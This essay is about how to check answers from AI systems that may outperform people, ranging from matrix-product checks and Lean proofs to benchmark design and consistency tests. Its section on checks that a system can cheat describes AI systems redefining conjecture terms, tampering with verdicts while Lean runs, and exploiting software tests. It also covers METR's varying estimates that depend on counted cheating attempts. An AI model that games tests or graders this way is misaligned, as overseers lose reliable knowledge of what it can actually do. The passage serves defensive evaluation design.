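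In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose a system gives C as the product of A and B. The checker tosses a coin for each column to make a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is correct, the two always match. Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, so 20 trials on the large matrices take about 6 billion, less than 1% of the work of finding the product.

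Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the system claims (4, 6) and (10, 13). There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fails |

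A wrong product passes each trial at most half the time. If C is wrong, AB − C has some nonzero entry d. In that entry's row, the test result is d × rⱼ plus a sum that doesn't depend on rⱼ, the coin toss for that column. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the result by d, so at least one of the two values gives a nonzero result and reveals the error. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent trials is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

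Unlike a faulty answer key, the test never rejects a correct product. But the checker must toss the coins after the system has answered, because a system given r = (1, 0) in advance could pass the test with the wrong product above.

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the more general idea of *program checking*. Their checker tests a program's answer to one particular question, and may ask the program further questions to do so. In one of their examples, a program claims that two large network diagrams, made of dots joined by lines, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one diagram by coin toss, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether it matches the first diagram. If the two diagrams really are different, a correct program always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled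 copy contains no clue about the coin toss, so the program will be wrong half the time. After 20 rounds without a mistake, the person using the checker can be almost sure that the diagrams differ, although she couldn't have worked it out herself.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Many questions can't be settled by giving one example. The largest of the four numbers in the puzzle is 7, which is 7/16 of 2⁴. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and settling that question takes a proof.

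Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but expert readers are slow and make mistakes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had responded, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong. In First Proof's second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and this work has to be repeated for every new system.

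A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the most prominent one in recent AI work, the author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can define an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. If a = k + k and b = m + m, the proof uses k + m to show that a + b is even. The kernel confirms that (k + m) + (k + m) equals (k + k) + (m + m), using facts about addition that it has already checked. The check doesn't depend on how k + m was found, so the kernel can check a proof that no person would have found.

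Lean errs mostly by failing correct arguments that people can't translate into it. Translation can take enormous work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The paper could cite a deep known result that the Lean version had to prove from scratch. Epoch AI is sure that Lean contains some bugs but expects it to accept a false proof only very rarely.

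### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel shows that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about.

Small conventions can make a formal statement differ from the intended one. When Lean works with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement that taking 1 from a number and adding it back changes nothing is therefore false, because 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. If a conjecture contained a slip like this, a system could "disprove" it without resolving the intended mathematical question.

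Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an AI agent that other researchers ran on 353 formal statements of problems Erdős had posed or studied. The agent resolved nine statements, covering seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the seven. One problem concerned the "density" of a set, a term with several meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

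OpenAI's larger claims raised the same difficulty in late 2026. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the proof in the paper has not been formally checked.

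In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless other methods also establish properties of the theory. Woit harshly criticizes the whole announcement, but this objection doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he notes that the physicists who assessed the material were mainly checking that the formal version agreed with the claims in words, which the kernel can't check.

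Judging a formal statement is much less work than refereeing its proof. The statement may take a few lines while the proof takes thousands, and an expert who couldn't have found the proof can often judge the statement.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected them for interest and difficulty. A system must write a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing public collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

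Each system gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems:

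| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the first run. The researchers rightly keep the extra attempts out of the score, because the other systems didn't get them.

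Problem 1 concerns sets of n numbers in which every subset has a different total. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough. In the best previous construction, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single OpenAI release that month. Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new systems, so Epoch AI plans to compare systems only on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

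### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the company had formalised "many" of the proofs in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

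OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the step with the sign error, but a human reader can easily miss it.

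Where a result has no formal proof, mathematicians have to check it by reading. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae relays his remarks and also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI garbage. A badly written proof can be correct, but a human referee will take longer to check it.

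The release also shows why the number of failures matters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published manuscripts for the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model succeeds on a tenth of hard problems or on a tenth of a list that included many easy ones.

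### Had people really tried?

Checking an answer can show that it is right, but to call the system superhuman, a tester also has to know how well people do on the same problem. The label "open" is a poor guide to that. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved were open mostly because people had ignored them. They were obscure and forgotten until the site revived them, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques.

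Problem 1 is at the other extreme. Erdős first worked on it in 1931, aged 18, and mathematicians had been tightening the known limits ever since. Evidence about particular people can also be persuasive. Epoch AI's other unsolved problems included a conjecture that Will Brian had published with Paul Larson in 2019. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* reports that the two had been unable to prove it then or in several later attempts. An AI system has since solved it. Few benchmarks have such a record of named experts trying and failing.

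Even so, solving an open problem isn't enough to make a system superhuman. Every mathematician who proves a new theorem does something nobody had done before, and that doesn't make each of them better than all the others. People also score zero by construction on a test made only of open problems, just as the validators score 100% on GPQA Diamond. Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved when he made his selection. The other 565, most of them presumably solved by people, were never eligible for the test.

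A fairer comparison would give the same unsolved problems to a system and to mathematicians under the same limits. Nobody has given mathematicians the 68 problems with 72 hours for each. They would probably solve very few, since decades of occasional effort had solved none, so Astra may well be better than a typical specialist under those limits. It would be harder to show that it is better than a specialist who has a year and can choose a promising problem and talk to colleagues.

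An answer can also be correct without being new. Scientific American describes a result by Astra that was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". People could have made that step, but as far as anyone knows they hadn't. The result is still evidence of the system's ability, though weaker evidence than a proof that needed a new idea.

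### Checks that a system can cheat

A check is useful only to the extent that it tests what the tester wants. For matrix multiplication, the test matches the definition of a correct answer exactly. Many automatic graders instead test for something that usually accompanies a right answer, so a system that looks for the easiest way to pass may do so without solving the problem.

HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, sometimes asks for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a long decimal. The grader compares the formula's value with the decimal. If the number were 3.14159265, the intended answer would be π, but 314,159,265 divided by 100 million would also match every digit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the benchmark therefore uses a language model to reject such answers, so the test again depends partly on a judge's opinion.

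The researchers designed their own grader on the assumption that the system will try to cheat. A submission might redefine a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivially true, or contain code that tampers with the verdict while Lean is running. The grader compiles each submission in a sealed environment and requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The researchers still have to trust the kernel, the grader and its sealed environment.

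Software tests are much easier to exploit. Some check too little, as in SWE-bench Pro, and an AI agent may also be able to read or change them.

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

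Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 100 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 40% | under 100 hours |
| Left out | 57% | over 100 hours |
| Counted as successes | 70% | over 100 hours |

Success rates usually fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the rate can move the horizon a long way. None of the three treatments is clearly right, because a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could do the task. The strictest count may therefore be too low, while the most generous one includes work the model never did. The range covers a factor of more than 20, so anyone could claim that the model handles tasks that take a working day or tasks that take several working weeks.

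A tester can reduce the problem by keeping the tests secret, as the checker in Freivalds' algorithm does with her random coin flips, and by reading records of what the system did. People have to read those records, or other programs do, and the programs may be fooled.

### Tests that can refute but not certify

Even when nobody can check an answer directly, a tester may be able to catch a system contradicting itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes giving a system several related inputs and testing whether its answers are consistent with each other. The tester needs to know how the right answers must relate to each other, but not the answers themselves.

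Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year and a 45% chance that it won't. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors total at least 15 points, so we can tell before the year ends that at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea to three tasks and found contradictions in each. In chess, positions that are equivalent under the rules must have equal values. For example, a position in which neither side can castle has the same value as its left-right mirror image. A strong engine sometimes gave equivalent positions opposing evaluations. In forecasting, GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. In the legal task, an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to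 his criminal record.

These contradictions prove that the system makes mistakes, but not that it is worse than people. The chess engine would still beat any grandmaster, and people contradict themselves too. The pathologists, for example, repeated only 53% of their atypia diagnoses. To refute a claim of superhuman performance, the tester would have to show that the system's errors are more frequent or more serious than those of the people it is compared with.

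Passing every consistency check proves even less about whether a system's answers are correct. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance is consistent, since its probabilities that the event will and won't happen add up to 100%. A judge that always refuses bail never contradicts itself, and a chess program that calls every position a draw gives mirror-image positions the same evaluation. A system that has learned a mistake shared by all its teachers will repeat it consistently, so consistency checks are weakest against the errors that most damage human answer keys.

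Consistency checks set an upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit. If a system answers 1,000 yes/no questions in two equivalent wordings and gives different answers to 60 of them, at least 60 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. Its accuracy is at most 97%, but it could be far lower, because the system may be wrong in both wordings of other questions. To certify a system, Xu and colleagues needed a lower limit for the system and an upper limit for people. A tester can find the upper limit for people by asking them the same questions twice in different words. If their answers differ on 20% of the pairs, their accuracy is at most 90%. The lower limit for the system has to come from another method.

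Software engineers have long faced this problem. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs for which testers have no practical way of knowing the right output, often because someone wrote the program to find an answer that nobody knew. Weyuker's suggestions included running such a program on simple cases with known answers, and comparing its output with that of a second program written independently for the same purpose.

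Testing an AI system on simple cases and comparing its answers with another system's can both reveal errors, but neither can rule them out. A system that solves every simple case may still fail on the hard ones it was built for. If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can agree because their programmers misread the same instruction, just as two radiologists can miss the same tumour.

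### Tasks with no useful check

An answer can be checked only if the task defines a correct answer in a way that a procedure can apply, as with products, proofs and sets of numbers. Consistency checks are useful only when rules connect the right answers to different questions. Forecasting has such rules because probabilities must add up.

Some judgements allow almost no checks of either kind. Whether cells count as atypical depends on how they look to a trained eye, and whether one essay is better than another depends on what readers value. The only consistency rules are trivial, such as that turning a slide upside down shouldn't change the diagnosis, and a system can pass them all while being badly mistaken.

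Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians have to judge whether it was worth proving, and they may take decades to agree. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right statements than to prove them.
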